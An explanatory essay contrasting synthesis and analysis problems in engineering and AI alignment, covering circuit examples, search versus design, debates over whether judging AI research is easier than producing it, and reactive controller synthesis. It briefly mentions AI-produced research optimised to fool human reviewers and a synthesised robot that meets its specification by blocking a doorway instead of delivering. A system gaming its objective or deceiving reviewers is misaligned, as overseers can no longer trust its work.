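# Synthesis problems and analysis problems in AI alignment research

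## Predicting, checking, explaining and designing a system

In engineering, a synthesis problem is to find a system that does what a specification requires. An analysis problem is to work out, from a given system or a record of its behaviour, what the system will do, whether it is correct, or how it works. For example, designing a circuit to produce a certain output is a synthesis problem, while working out the output of an existing circuit is an analysis problem. Control engineers, programmers, economists and neuroscientists all face versions of one task or the other, often under different names.

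AI alignment research contains both synthesis and analysis problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition of alignment: making an AI's goals, values and behaviours consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Scientists still largely do not know what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so much current research uses a shorter working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." Most of these systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, given by a number called a weight. Developers train a network rather than writing its rules by hand. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a training algorithm runs the network on a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights to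 reduce its mistakes. Training uses broad data first (pre-training), then narrower data and feedback about which outputs people want (post-training).

Which research deserves effort depends partly on whether making such a network behave as intended is a synthesis problem, an analysis problem or a mixture of the two. Older engineering fields have long worked on both kinds of problem, but comparing those fields with alignment requires definitions that apply to all of them.

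### Four problems about one system

Let S be a system and let e be an environment, meaning everything outside S that supplies its inputs and that the designer does not choose. B(S, e) is the behaviour of S in e. A specification, φ, is a statement of what the system must do, fixed independently of how the system is built. The four problems of predicting, checking, explaining and designing a system can all be stated in these terms.

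| Problem | What one has | What one wants |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | S and e | B(S, e) |
| Verification | S and φ | whether B(S, e) meets φ for every allowed e |
| Identification, or explanation | observed behaviour | the system, parameter or cause that produced it |
| Synthesis | φ | an S such that B(S, e) meets φ for every allowed e, or a demonstration that no such S exists |

Prediction, verification and identification are all analysis problems, because in each one people want to learn something about a system that already exists. In a synthesis problem, they have to find the system itself. Any method of finding it counts as synthesis, including assembling parts they understand and generating candidates to test.

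Computer scientists have defined verification and synthesis most exactly. *Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012) describes verification as the yes-or-no question of whether a model of the system satisfies a property in a model of its environment. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run in which the system violates the property. Some tools also back a "yes" with a proof or certificate. One environment in which the property fails is enough for a "no", while a "yes" has to cover every allowed environment, including those nobody has tried. Testing a system means predicting or observing its behavior in a sample of environments, so it can refute correctness but can establish it only if the sample covers all the cases.

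Seshia describes synthesis as a game between the system and its environment. The designer looks for a winning strategy for the system, one that satisfies the specification whatever inputs the environment generates. If one exists, the specification is realisable. Kupferman and Leshkowitz (2025), in *Synthesis with Guided Environments*, likewise define the problem as generating a system that satisfies the specification "in all environments", and treat the environment as hostile. The designer chooses S first, and that same S must then satisfy the specification in every e. Finding a different suitable system for each environment is much easier but usually useless, since the designer cannot choose the environment.

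Synthesis is also typically harder to compute than verification for the same class of systems and specifications. Seshia gives the example of combinational circuits, whose outputs depend only on their present inputs. Engineers in industry routinely check whether two such circuits are equivalent, but synthesising one from a finite set of components belongs to a harder complexity class and is feasible only in very limited settings. Each task still relies on the other. Synthesis programs use verifiers, at least to check their output. Verification often requires an intermediate object, such as an inductive invariant (a statement that is true at the start and that every step of the system preserves), and finding one is itself a small synthesis problem.

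The result of either task is only as good as φ and the model of e. Seshia notes that specifications in industry are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent, and that engineers can miss bugs because they modelled the environment wrongly. Whether verification is finished often depends on whether the engineers have written down enough of the right properties.

### A voltage divider

A voltage divider is a simple circuit that shows all four problems. It consists of two resistors, R1 and R2, in series across a supply, with the output taken across R2. As long as nothing draws current from the output,

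Vout = Vin · R2 / (R1 + R2).

Prediction is arithmetic. With R1 = 2 kΩ, R2 = 1 kΩ and a 9 V supply, the output is 3 V.

For verification, suppose the specification requires an output between 2.9 V and 3.0 V from the 9 V supply, and the environment is any device with a resistance of at least 10 kΩ that a user connects to the output. The device sits in parallel with R2 and lowers the output most when its own resistance is lowest, so a single calculation at 10 kΩ covers infinitely many cases. With the 2 kΩ and 1 kΩ pair, the output at 10 kΩ is 2.81 V, so the design fails and the 10 kΩ device is the counterexample. With a pair of 1 kΩ and 500 Ω, the output is just over 2.90 V, so the design passes for every allowed device. One calculation is enough because the engineer understands how the circuit responds to a load; without that understanding, the engineer could only try one device after another.

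Now suppose the resistors are inside a sealed box, and someone with a voltmeter wants to know their values. The meter shows 3 V from a 9 V supply, so the formula gives only R1 = 2·R2. The box might contain 2 kΩ and 1 kΩ, or 20 Ω and 10 Ω. Repeating the measurement at other supply voltages does not help, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the resistances. If the current from the supply is also measured and is 3 mA at 9 V, the two resistances must add up to 3 kΩ, so they are 2 kΩ and 1 kΩ. A quantity is identifiable if the available data and assumptions determine it uniquely. Here, only the ratio is identifiable from the voltages alone.

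The choice of experiment can matter just as much in practical applications. *Parameter Identification* (Burger, 2005) considers how to use measurements of the solution to a groundwater equation to recover how easily water passes through the ground. In its one-dimensional example, suitable water sources make this parameter unique almost everywhere. With no source, the solution is zero whatever the ground is like, so measurements cannot recover the parameter.

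A designer who wants 3 V from 9 V, with nothing connected to the output, arrives at the same equation, R1 = 2·R2. The person with the voltmeter couldn't determine the resistor values because many pairs satisfy this equation, but the designer can use whichever of those pairs is available.

If the designer instead wants 12 V from 9 V, the formula gives R1 = −R2/4, a negative resistance, so the specification is unrealisable with two ordinary resistors. Circuits with other components can raise a voltage. A claim that something cannot be built always depends on what the builder is assumed to be allowed to use.

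The environment can also make a specification unrealisable. Suppose the supply may be anywhere from 8 V to 10 V and the output must stay between 2.9 V and 3.0 V. The divider then has to pass on at least 36% of the input at 8 V and at most 30% at 10 V. A suitable pair of resistors exists for any one supply voltage, but no pair works across the whole range. An engineer would instead use a voltage regulator, a circuit that adjusts itself to hold its output steady.

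### Existence and uniqueness

The divider example illustrates a general difference between identification and synthesis. An identification problem has a solution, though it may not be unique, whereas a synthesis problem may have no solution. Having several solutions to a synthesis problem is usually welcome.

Di Barba writes in *Lecture Notes on Inverse Problems in Electromagnetism* that identification problems always have at least one solution, while an optimal design problem may have none. *Inverse Problems*, an introduction to the field by a University of Waterloo research laboratory, explains why. When an experimenter estimates a parameter from data, "something is responsible for the observed system response," but a designer may specify an outcome that the system cannot produce. The laboratory illustrates estimation with a knight who tries to tell from footprints which kind of dragon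 he is hunting. Some dragon left the prints, but several kinds may leave similar ones. Its example of design is a shopper buying orange juice, who may find the shop sold out but can take either of two good brands if they are the same price.

In identification, the analyst can count on the data having a cause, but not on that cause being the kind they are looking for. Suppose the voltmeter on the sealed box reads 9.2 V from the 9 V supply. No pair of resistors caused that reading, but something did, perhaps a faulty meter or a component other than a resistor. Even when a model does match the data, it may be wrong. The lecture notes *Inverse problems*, an introduction for people who calibrate financial models, warn that a candidate can reproduce the measurements closely and still be far from the true answer.

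The designer can safely choose any system that meets φ only if φ covers everything the designer cares about. Resistors of 2 Ω and 1 Ω produce 3 V from 9 V as exactly as any other pair in the same ratio, but they also draw 3 A and give off 27 W of heat, which would ruin most small resistors. A specification that covers only the output voltage is underspecified, because systems the designer does not want also meet it.

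Designers and analysts have different remedies when they cannot solve a problem as posed. *The Potential Analogue Method of Network Synthesis*, a Bell Labs article from April 1951, presents the synthesis of electrical networks as the inverse of the "much simpler" problem of analysing them. It notes that a physical network can realise only some target characteristics, and that where a solution exists it will not be unique. Cost also limits the number of components, so an exact match may not be possible. The designer then loosens the specification and looks for a network that approximates the target to a stated tolerance, over a stated range of frequencies, with a reasonable number of components. An analyst cannot change the facts, and has to collect different data or bring in further assumptions.

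Trained neural networks fit this scheme, but they are hard to explain. The developers hold every weight, so they know S in full and can predict its behaviour on any one input by running it. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that the inner workings of these models "remain poorly understood". Two resistances and a formula explain the voltage divider, but the complete list of a large network's weights explains very little to a person. Explaining the network has to mean finding a shorter account of what the weights compute, and that account may not be unique, because more than one may fit the behaviour that researchers have observed. Verification is difficult because it covers every allowed environment. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results of pre-release tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

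### "Inverse problem" and an older sense of "analysis"

In the literature, "inverse problem" can refer to either an analysis problem or a synthesis problem. A direct problem runs from cause to effect, and an inverse problem runs from effect back to cause. Kaltenbacher's definition in *Methods for Inverse Problems* includes both the search for causes of observed effects, which she calls identification, and the search for causes of desired effects, which she calls optimization. In the sense used here, identification is an analysis problem and optimization is a synthesis problem.

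Both kinds of problem go under one name because they share most of their mathematics. Di Barba gives the example of a conductor carrying an electric current. The direct problem is to compute the magnetic field from a known distribution of current. Finding the current from the field means solving an integral equation in which the current is the unknown. The equation has the same form whether an engineer measured the field or a customer specified it. In either case, an engineer can guess a current, compute its field, compare that with the measured or specified field, and adjust the guess to reduce the difference. In both versions, a small change in the data can also produce a large change in the answer.

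Inverse problems about observed effects also differ in what is unknown. In the terms of *Inverse problems*, the unknown may be the input, given the system and its output, or the system's parameters, given the input and output. In 1846, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked back from recorded positions of Uranus to predict where observers would find another planet, Neptune. He could not change those positions to make the problem easier, as a designer might loosen a specification.

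According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analysis*, most people now think of analysis as breaking something down into its components, but for the ancient Greek geometers it meant working backwards from the thing sought. In the classic account, written by Pappus around 300 AD, the geometer assumes the desired result, asks what it would follow from, and continues back until they reach something they already know. In synthesis, the geometer then follows the steps forwards to produce a proof or a construction.

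The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Conceptions of Analysis* describes how Pappus also divided analysis by its purpose. Theoretical analysis seeks the truth of a proposition, such as Pythagoras's theorem. Problematical analysis seeks a way to construct something, such as an equilateral triangle on a given line, and if working backward leads to something impossible, the construction is impossible too. A modern engineer would call this second task a synthesis problem, and an impossible construction corresponds to an unrealisable specification.

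## Building by design and building by search

Engineers can use design or search to synthesize a system that meets a specification. In design, they assemble the system from parts they already understand, as with the two resistors in the voltage divider. Search involves generating many candidates, scoring them and keeping the best, and the engineer need not learn how it works. Developers design the program that trains a neural network, but the training itself is a search in which each adjustment of the weights produces a new candidate to score.

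*Search versus design* (Flint, 2020) argues that the choice between design and search affects whether people can trust the result.

### Flint's argument

Flint describes design as a loop of construction and factorisation. During construction, people put materials together and find out how they behave. During factorisation, they rearrange what they have built into parts, each with a short description of what it does. A programmer might write one long function until it works, then move the lines that minimise some quantity into a separate function with a one-line description, so that they only have to remember the description. Without factorisation, the program becomes tangled. Dividing the program into parts before building anything also tends to fail, because the programmer does not yet know enough about the materials.

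For Flint, a good account of a part is both simple and accurate. It is simple if a person can grasp it easily, even if it is long, since many people follow complicated social situations more readily than abstract algebra. It is accurate if people can treat the part as though it were as simple as the account, without harm or surprise. An artefact is comprehensible if it has such an account and consists of comprehensible parts, with only limited extra work joining them. A car meets this definition, but a tree does not, even after centuries of study.

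Flint's evidence about design is partly introspective. He spent about five hours writing a small program, stopping every ten minutes to note what he was doing, and little of it resembled search. He also settled details of the goal as he went, whereas a search needs its objective at the start. One programmer's notes on one project are weak evidence, and Flint acknowledged that some search might have happened below his awareness.

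Flint's second premise is that search constructs and scores candidates but does not factorise them. The score depends only on what a candidate does, so a comprehensible candidate has no advantage over a tangled one. Flint also expects comprehensible systems to be a tiny share of all possible systems, just as most possible valid computer programs would be a mess. Training would therefore probably move away from a comprehensible network even if it started from one.

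Flint's third premise is that people need to know how a complex artefact works before they can trust it, although tests may be enough for a simple one. The US aviation regulator, for example, considers the manufacturer's description of an aircraft's subsystems as well as the results of test flights. Flint concludes that search produces effective artefacts that people cannot yet trust, and that developers have strong economic reasons to deploy them anyway.

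Flint illustrates this with a program that has to sort lists of integers, where a single wrong output would be deadly. Conditions for training a neural network are ideal, since the developer can generate unlimited examples with correct answers. But even if the network passes every test, it might fail on longer lists or larger integers than those tested. To trust it, Flint would trace how each layer processes the numbers, write down what each piece seems to do, and then check whether the whole procedure sorts correctly. The author of an ordinary sorting algorithm understands the procedure from the start and can reason about lists of any length. Similarly, the engineer with the voltage divider could cover every allowed device with one calculation.

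Flint proposed automating design, so that computers would produce artefacts together with explanations of them. In the comments on *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already told him that the success of design in other fields was a reason for hope, but that in AI it was being "badly outperformed by search". Language models can now automate part of what Flint described by writing documented programs divided into functions, but developers still find the models themselves by search.

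### Objections and replies

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the essay for his newsletter, objected to the sorting example. He would rather have a network that had passed millions of representative tests sort the numbers than a human. He thought it would be better still to avoid building a system in which one wrong output is catastrophic. Flint agreed that his example was unrealistically strict, but replied that advanced AI would have to satisfy some conditions at every step, and that people could confirm this only by looking inside the system. Shah doubted that keeping an AI's intentions aligned was like getting every output right, since a system does not rethink its goals before each small action. The case for design is therefore strongest where a property must always hold and a failure cannot be contained.

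Other commenters questioned the premise about factorisation. Evolution is a search, yet animals have bones, muscles and digestive organs that people can partly understand. Flint accepted that search can produce separate parts, but explanations of those parts do not come with it, and biologists have had to work them out. Search is also much older than machine learning. Farmers bred crops and livestock for thousands of years with little understanding of how the traits arose, and drug developers still rely heavily on trial and error. People come to trust many of these products, although it is hard to establish that a drug is safe.

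Another objection was that a program with a formal proof that it sorts correctly deserves trust even if nobody understands it. This is an exception to Flint's third premise, but it applies only when someone can state the specification formally and find a proof, which is far easier for sorting than for behaving as a developer intends.

Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, thought Flint had drawn too sharp a line between explaining a network after training and making it comprehensible during training. Developers could use a method of inspection as a training objective, rewarding networks that pass. Flint's exchange with Christiano raises a difficulty for this idea. Christiano had asked whether an artefact works because of its account or because it scored well, and doubted that searching for an artefact and its account together would make the artefact safer. Flint answered that an account,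 like an air conditioner's manual, has to be true but need not be the reason the machine works. He said such a search would provide no basis for telling whether an account was faithful. Hubinger's proposal would similarly need a method of inspection that stays accurate when networks are trained to pass it.

Shah also thought automated design would look much like existing proposals in which an AI system explains its work and a human checks the explanation.

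### Braitenberg's vehicles

An engineer who finds a system by search has to work out afterwards how it works. In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg argued that analysing a system is harder than inventing one, and called this the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's introduction to a simulator of his machines, explains that, by this law, guessing a structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that behaves that way.

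One of Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, one on each side. Each sensor drives the motor on its own side, and more light makes the motor run faster. When a lamp is on the left, the left motor runs faster and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. It slows down as it gets darker. If the builder crosses the wires, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it approaches. Braitenberg joked that an observer would call the first vehicle a coward and the second aggressive.

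These machines are easy to build. Cosma Shalizi notes in a review of the book that all of them could exist and that people had made very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s. Hogg, Martin and Resnick describe twelve that they made from modified LEGO bricks in *Braitenberg Creatures* (1991).

An observer who sees only the behaviour has a harder task. A vehicle will turn towards a lamp if crossed wires speed its motors up, but also if uncrossed wires slow them down. The path alone may not identify the wiring, so the observer has to notice whether the vehicle speeds up or slows down near the lamp. Even then, a small computer with a map of the room could imitate either vehicle. Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson (2010), in *From Bricks to Brains*, quote Braitenberg's explanation that an analyst "has to search for the way", while someone who deduces behaviour from a known mechanism follows a straight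 path.

Analysts may also propose more machinery than a system contains. Dawson and colleagues give the example of female crickets, which find a mate by following a male's song. Researchers typically assumed that a cricket had one mechanism for locating the song and another for analysing its pattern. Barbara Webb and her colleagues built a robot with a circuit of four simulated neurons, intended only to turn it towards the side the sound came from. The robot followed songs, but less well when the researchers changed the interval between syllables. It could also pick one song when several speakers played at once. Both results looked like song analysis but came from the timing of the circuit and the distance between the robot's ears. The robot shows that much of the evidence for a separate analyser was also consistent with a simpler mechanism, though it doesn't prove that crickets use the same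 circuit.

Braitenberg's law is weaker evidence about synthesis in general. Braitenberg chose the wiring and then considered what the vehicle would do, so he had no specification to meet. Inventing some vehicle with interesting behaviour is much easier than finding one that behaves as required in every allowed environment. The vehicles are also tiny, and a person designed them. Even so, when the sensors affect the motors in more complicated ways, the builder may have to run the vehicle to learn what it will do.

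Researchers can read every weight in a trained network and repeat any run, while the observer of Braitenberg's vehicles has only their behaviour to study. However, nobody chose the network's weights one at a time for a known purpose, so its developers, unlike a vehicle's builder, start without an explanation of how it works.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

A search also depends on how well its score measures quality. If candidates can score well without being good, more searching may only find candidates that score higher without being better. People who hope to use search therefore often rely on the claim that recognising a good system is easier than producing one.

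Many tasks are easier to check than to solve. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. He considers this asymmetry increasingly important because of progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike applies the idea to work that people cannot easily judge alone. A person may miss subtle bugs in a large program written by AI, but if another model points to a possible bug, the person can check that claim more easily than they could have found the bug.

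Leike proposed in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that developers build an AI system just good enough to help find better alignment techniques. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that optimising for research that impresses human reviewers also rewards research that fools them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Wentworth argued that judging research is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields have robust formulations of their concepts, which alignment does not yet have. Christiano answered that recognising a robust formulation is much easier than coming up with one.

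Wentworth also made a counting argument. Another commenter illustrated a similar idea by supposing that, of all documents of a certain length, 2^200 would look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer and 2^100 would actually work. A random choice from the promising ones would then succeed with probability 2^−100. Christiano objected that the same argument would count against nearly everything humans write, and that it barely depended on how good the reviewer was. Wentworth replied that human authors can also draw on how they reached a proposal. A further reply under *A minimal viable product for alignment* noted that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to have come from a process that selects for hidden flaws. The counting argument shows that looking good is not enough, but it cannot give the real odds, because neither people nor trained models choose at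 random from everything that would pass review.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth gave a case where generating a solution is easier than verifying one. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Christiano replied that someone who asks for a program that halts doesn't have to judge every possible program. They can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt, just as someone who asks for a tall pile of sand can reject a borderline one.

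Wentworth thought this would fail against an adversary, who would look for programs that only seem obviously right. He thought, for example, that confirming a program has no security holes is harder than writing one without them. Christiano agreed about arbitrary software, but said people can usually check a correct claim that a program has a hole, and that other AI systems could make such claims. He asked for examples of holes that are hard to recognise even after someone points them out. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples was very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice them, and suggested looking at a contest for deliberately obscure programs. Christiano had looked at entries to a similar contest, for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Another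 commenter added that fixing each reported problem does not show that none remain. Christiano's method is good at producing counterexamples, but a guarantee must also cover problems nobody has reported.

The two sides also disagreed about ciphers, which are methods of encrypting messages. Christiano said there was "basically no question" that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one. A sceptical commenter cited AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers first had to discover the kinds of attack that a cipher must resist, and the commenter guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps 10% as much effort as acquiring it. Nobody knew how to prove AES secure, and the commenter suspected that once people could reliably recognise a secure cipher, finding one would be trivial by comparison.

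The 10% figure is a guess, and it counts all the research on attacks as part of the work of judging, although designers needed that research too. Christiano's comparison is fair for a field that already knows what to look for. In a newer field, someone has to do the research to learn what to look for before anyone can judge the work well, and this extra work matters most to people who hope to delegate alignment research to AI.

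Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that close research into almost any object in his house would reveal flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know to look for these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He gives choosing a fridge as an example of a problem whose answer he cannot check, because he could not write a test for which fridge best serves his long-term values. A commenter pointed out that this differs from a well-defined problem whose answers are hard to check. The fridge problem has no specification, so its answers cannot be verified in the strict sense.

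People judge work without a complete specification better in some fields than in others. Carlsmith (2025, *Can we safely automate alignment research*) thinks human evaluation has a decent record in biology, physics and computer science, and a worse one in philosophy and futurism. He expects much of alignment research to resemble the sciences, where experiments can correct a mistaken judgement. In 2022 Christiano placed alignment "somewhere in the middle", with some kinds of work much easier to evaluate than others. Leike thought it unlikely that reviewers alone could reliably reject every bad proposal, but he was more optimistic about reviewers with AI assistance. He noted that they could reject many good proposals as long as they accepted no bad ones, because more computation would produce more proposals.

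## Synthesising controllers from a specification

Most of the work that Christiano and Wentworth argued about has no precise specification, but computer scientists have also studied synthesis from specifications that are exact logical formulas. This is called reactive synthesis because the system, such as a lift controller or a communications chip, keeps reacting to its surroundings and never finishes.

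### Church's problem

The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957. Time advances in steps, and the inputs and outputs are on/off signals. At each step a circuit must set its outputs using only the inputs it has received so far. Church asked for a procedure that takes a formula about infinite sequences of inputs and outputs and finds a circuit that satisfies it for every infinite sequence of inputs.

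Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* recounts how Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as the kind of game that Seshia describes. In each round, the environment player sets the inputs, and then the system player sets the outputs. The play goes on forever, and the system player wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the formula.

The board is finite even though each play is infinite. An algorithm first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the play and tracks what the formula still requires. The automaton's current state is the position on the board.

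In the simplest games, the system only has to avoid certain bad positions. The algorithm starts with the set of these positions and works backwards. It adds every position from which the environment can move into the set, and every position from which all of the system's moves lead into it. It repeats this until there is nothing left to add. If the starting position is still outside the set, the system can win by staying outside it.

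Formulas about what must eventually happen lead to more complicated games, but one player still has a winning strategy, and the algorithm can work out which. If the system player wins, its strategy needs only finite memory, so an engineer can build it as a circuit. If the environment player wins, its strategy shows that the specification is unrealisable.

### An arbiter for two clients

Finkbeiner's main example is an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two clients may use a shared resource such as a communication bus. Client 1 turns on the signal r1 to request the bus and waits for the arbiter to turn on the grant signal g1. Client 2 does the same with r2 and g2.

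Engineers usually write such specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step from now on", F means "now or at some later step", and X means "at the next step". The arbiter has three requirements:

- G ¬(g1 ∧ g2): the arbiter never grants the bus to both clients at once.
- G (r1 → F g1): whenever client 1 makes a request, it gets a grant then or later.
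- G (r2 → F g2): the same holds for client 2.

A machine that ignores its inputs and grants the bus to client 1 on odd steps and client 2 on even steps never issues two grants at once, and no client waits more than one step. It therefore meets all three requirements in every environment, and it is simpler than an arbiter that remembers who has asked and answers each request in turn.

If the engineer wanted grants to depend on requests, the formula underspecifies the arbiter. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, describe another machine that satisfies the same formula, which answers requests at once but favours client 1 when both clients ask together. The formula does not say which client should have priority, so the synthesis tool, rather than the engineer, had to set it.

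Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest ruling out the alternating machine by changing the arrow to "if and only if", which gives G (r1 ↔ F g1). Taken literally, this makes the specification unrealisable. If client 1 doesn't request a grant at one step, the formula forbids every later grant to client 1, but the client may request one at the next step. Dimitrova (2025), in *Synthesis of Infinite-State Reactive Systems (Part 1)*, gives a formula that works. It forbids a grant before the client's first request and another grant until the client has asked again.

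### Satisfiable but unrealisable

A formula is satisfiable if at least one sequence of inputs and outputs meets it. Realisability is stronger, because a single system has to meet the formula for all inputs. Dimitrova's example is an arbiter that must grant every request at the next step and never issue two grants at once. This specification is satisfiable, since the clients might never make requests at the same time, but it is unrealisable because the arbiter cannot meet both requirements if they do.

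In that example, some inputs leave the arbiter with no correct response. A specification can be unrealisable even when every input sequence has one. Take a system with one input i and one output o, and require the output now to equal the input one step later:

G (o ↔ X i).

Anyone who has the whole input sequence in advance can produce the right outputs by copying it one step early. But a system must set o before i arrives, so the environment can then set i to the opposite value.

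Testing may not reveal this kind of impossibility. Suppose the system only has to guess the next input correctly once. This weaker requirement is still unrealisable, because the environment can contradict every guess. But Kress-Gazit and Torfah show that no finite list of test inputs can expose the problem, because a system built with knowledge of the list could wait until the inputs so far matched only one entry and then guess correctly.

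Engineers can often make a specification realisable by assuming more about the environment. Kress-Gazit and Torfah add an external signal, *a*, to the arbiter and forbid all grants while it is off. The environment can then keep the signal off forever, leaving a request unanswered. If the engineer assumes that the signal comes on infinitely often, the specification becomes realisable. The engineer can instead weaken the arbiter's guarantee, for instance by not requiring it to answer a request until the signal comes on.

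### The cost of synthesis

Büchi and Landweber showed that an algorithm exists, but not that it is practical to run. With the logic they used, the computation needed to translate a formula into an automaton can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials. Larry Stockmeyer wrote in his 1974 thesis that any attempt to find an efficient algorithm was "foredoomed".

LTL reduced the computation needed for synthesis, though synthesis still needed much more than verification. Checking a given finite-state machine against an LTL formula is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Synthesis from LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in time on the order of 2^(2^n), where n is polynomial in the length of the formula. The value of 2^(2^n) is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion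 for n = 6.

The two exponentials come from separate steps. Translating the formula into an automaton can produce one exponentially larger than the formula. This automaton may also be nondeterministic, which means that it can in effect guess what comes later. An algorithm that checks a finished machine can use such an automaton, but a player in the game has to move before the future is known. The synthesis algorithm therefore also has to make the automaton deterministic, which can make it exponentially larger again.

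The lecture notes *Reactive Synthesis* question whether the comparison with verification is fair. Some short LTL formulas have only very large implementations, so any method needs a long time just to write the answer down. The size of the system counts as part of the input in verification, but the standard measure for synthesis counts only the formula, so a large system adds to the measured difficulty.

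Bounded synthesis looks for small systems first. The algorithm fixes a number of states, generates logical constraints that can be satisfied only if a correct machine of that size exists, and passes them to a general-purpose solver. If the solver finds no machine, the algorithm increases the number of states and tries again. Finkbeiner notes that realisable specifications often have reasonably small implementations, even though the theoretical bound on their size is enormous.

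The objection explains much of the gap, but finding a small machine is still harder than checking one. A four-state machine with two request signals and two grant signals has a table of 16 entries, one for each combination of state and requests. Each entry has 16 possible values, so there are 16^16 ways to fill in the table, or about 18 billion billion. A good solver rules out most of these without trying them one by one, whereas a model checker, a program that verifies a finite-state system against a temporal formula, has only one completed table to check.

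Synthesis can become undecidable when several components each see only part of the inputs, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every specification. Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1990 that this happens even with two independent components. Synthesis remains decidable for a pipeline, where each component passes information to the next. Finkbeiner explains that undecidability arises when two components receive information from the environment and neither can fully deduce what the other has learned.

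### Assumptions and guarantees

Researchers made synthesis more practical by restricting what engineers could specify. The best-known restriction is GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, which Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced in 2006. A GR(1) specification says that if certain assumptions about the environment hold, the system gives certain guarantees. Both sides can include conditions on the starting state, rules about each step, and goals that must come true infinitely often. At its core is a formula of this form:

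(GF p1 ∧ … ∧ GF pm) → (GF q1 ∧ … ∧ GF qn).

Here GF p means that p is true infinitely often, and each p and q describes a single moment. The arbiter's requirement that every request eventually gets a grant does not have this form, because it connects two moments. The engineer can add a memory bit that is on while a request is waiting, and require the bit to be off infinitely often.

With GR(1), the engineer in effect supplies the automaton, so the algorithm avoids the two computationally demanding translations. It treats the guarantees as goals that the system pursues in turn, returning to the first after reaching the last. For each goal, it computes the positions from which the system can either force progress towards the goal or keep the play where one of the assumptions stays false. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) shows that this takes a number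 of steps proportional to m·n·N², where N is the number of states in the design and each step processes a whole set of states at once. N can grow exponentially with the number of signals, so even GR(1) problems can be large.

A specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold" is also true when the assumptions fail, so a system can satisfy it by making them fail. Suppose an engineer specifies that a robot must keep delivering parcels if a door keeps opening, and the door cannot open while something stands in the doorway. The robot can satisfy the specification by parking in the doorway, without delivering anything. Likewise, in the games that Bloem and colleagues define, the system wins if it leaves the environment with no legal move.

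Even a system that does nothing to make its assumptions false may be unsafe when they turn out to be wrong. Bloem and colleagues say that one disadvantage of their algorithm is that the system it produces can behave arbitrarily as soon as the environment violates an assumption. They had developed other algorithms that produce reasonable behaviour in such cases.

### The record of reactive synthesis

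The best-documented industrial example is an arbiter for a bus in AMBA, the chip designer ARM's standard for connecting the parts of a chip. Up to 16 "masters", such as processor cores, start transfers on the bus, and up to 16 "slaves" respond. The arbiter decides which master may use the bus.

Bloem and colleagues wrote the arbiter's specification as four assumptions and eleven guarantees. One assumption is that no slave stays busy forever. One guarantee is that the arbiter treats the masters fairly, which ARM's standard does not require. Without this guarantee, they note, the arbiter would not need to serve any master.

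Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. With ten masters, the circuit was about a hundred times larger than one written by hand. The handwritten circuit barely grew with more masters, because a person can see that the same pattern works for any number of them. Later work synthesised a circuit for all 16 masters.

The specification was more successful. It was short and easy to change, and staff at ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in an early version. Bloem and colleagues doubted that they could have made it complete and consistent without the synthesis tool. Mistakes showed up when the specification became unrealisable or the circuit behaved absurdly, though tracing the cause was difficult. Synthesis removed the need to check the circuit against the formula, but engineers still had to check that the formula matched their intent.

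Finkbeiner also describes synthesised device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. The operating system's requests are the environment's moves, and the driver has to choose commands that make the device respond correctly. Researchers have synthesised low-level drivers for an Intel network controller, a serial port and a memory-card controller. Others have used GR(1) to generate controllers for robots, including cars that search for a parking space.

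An annual competition has tested synthesis tools since 2014. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015) reports that none of the five tools entered could solve all 569 problems in the category for deciding only whether a specification was realisable, and 13 problems were not solved by any tool. Of the problems a tool could solve within 5,000 seconds, it solved between 90% and 95% in less than 600 seconds. The difficulty rose so steeply that extra time helped little.

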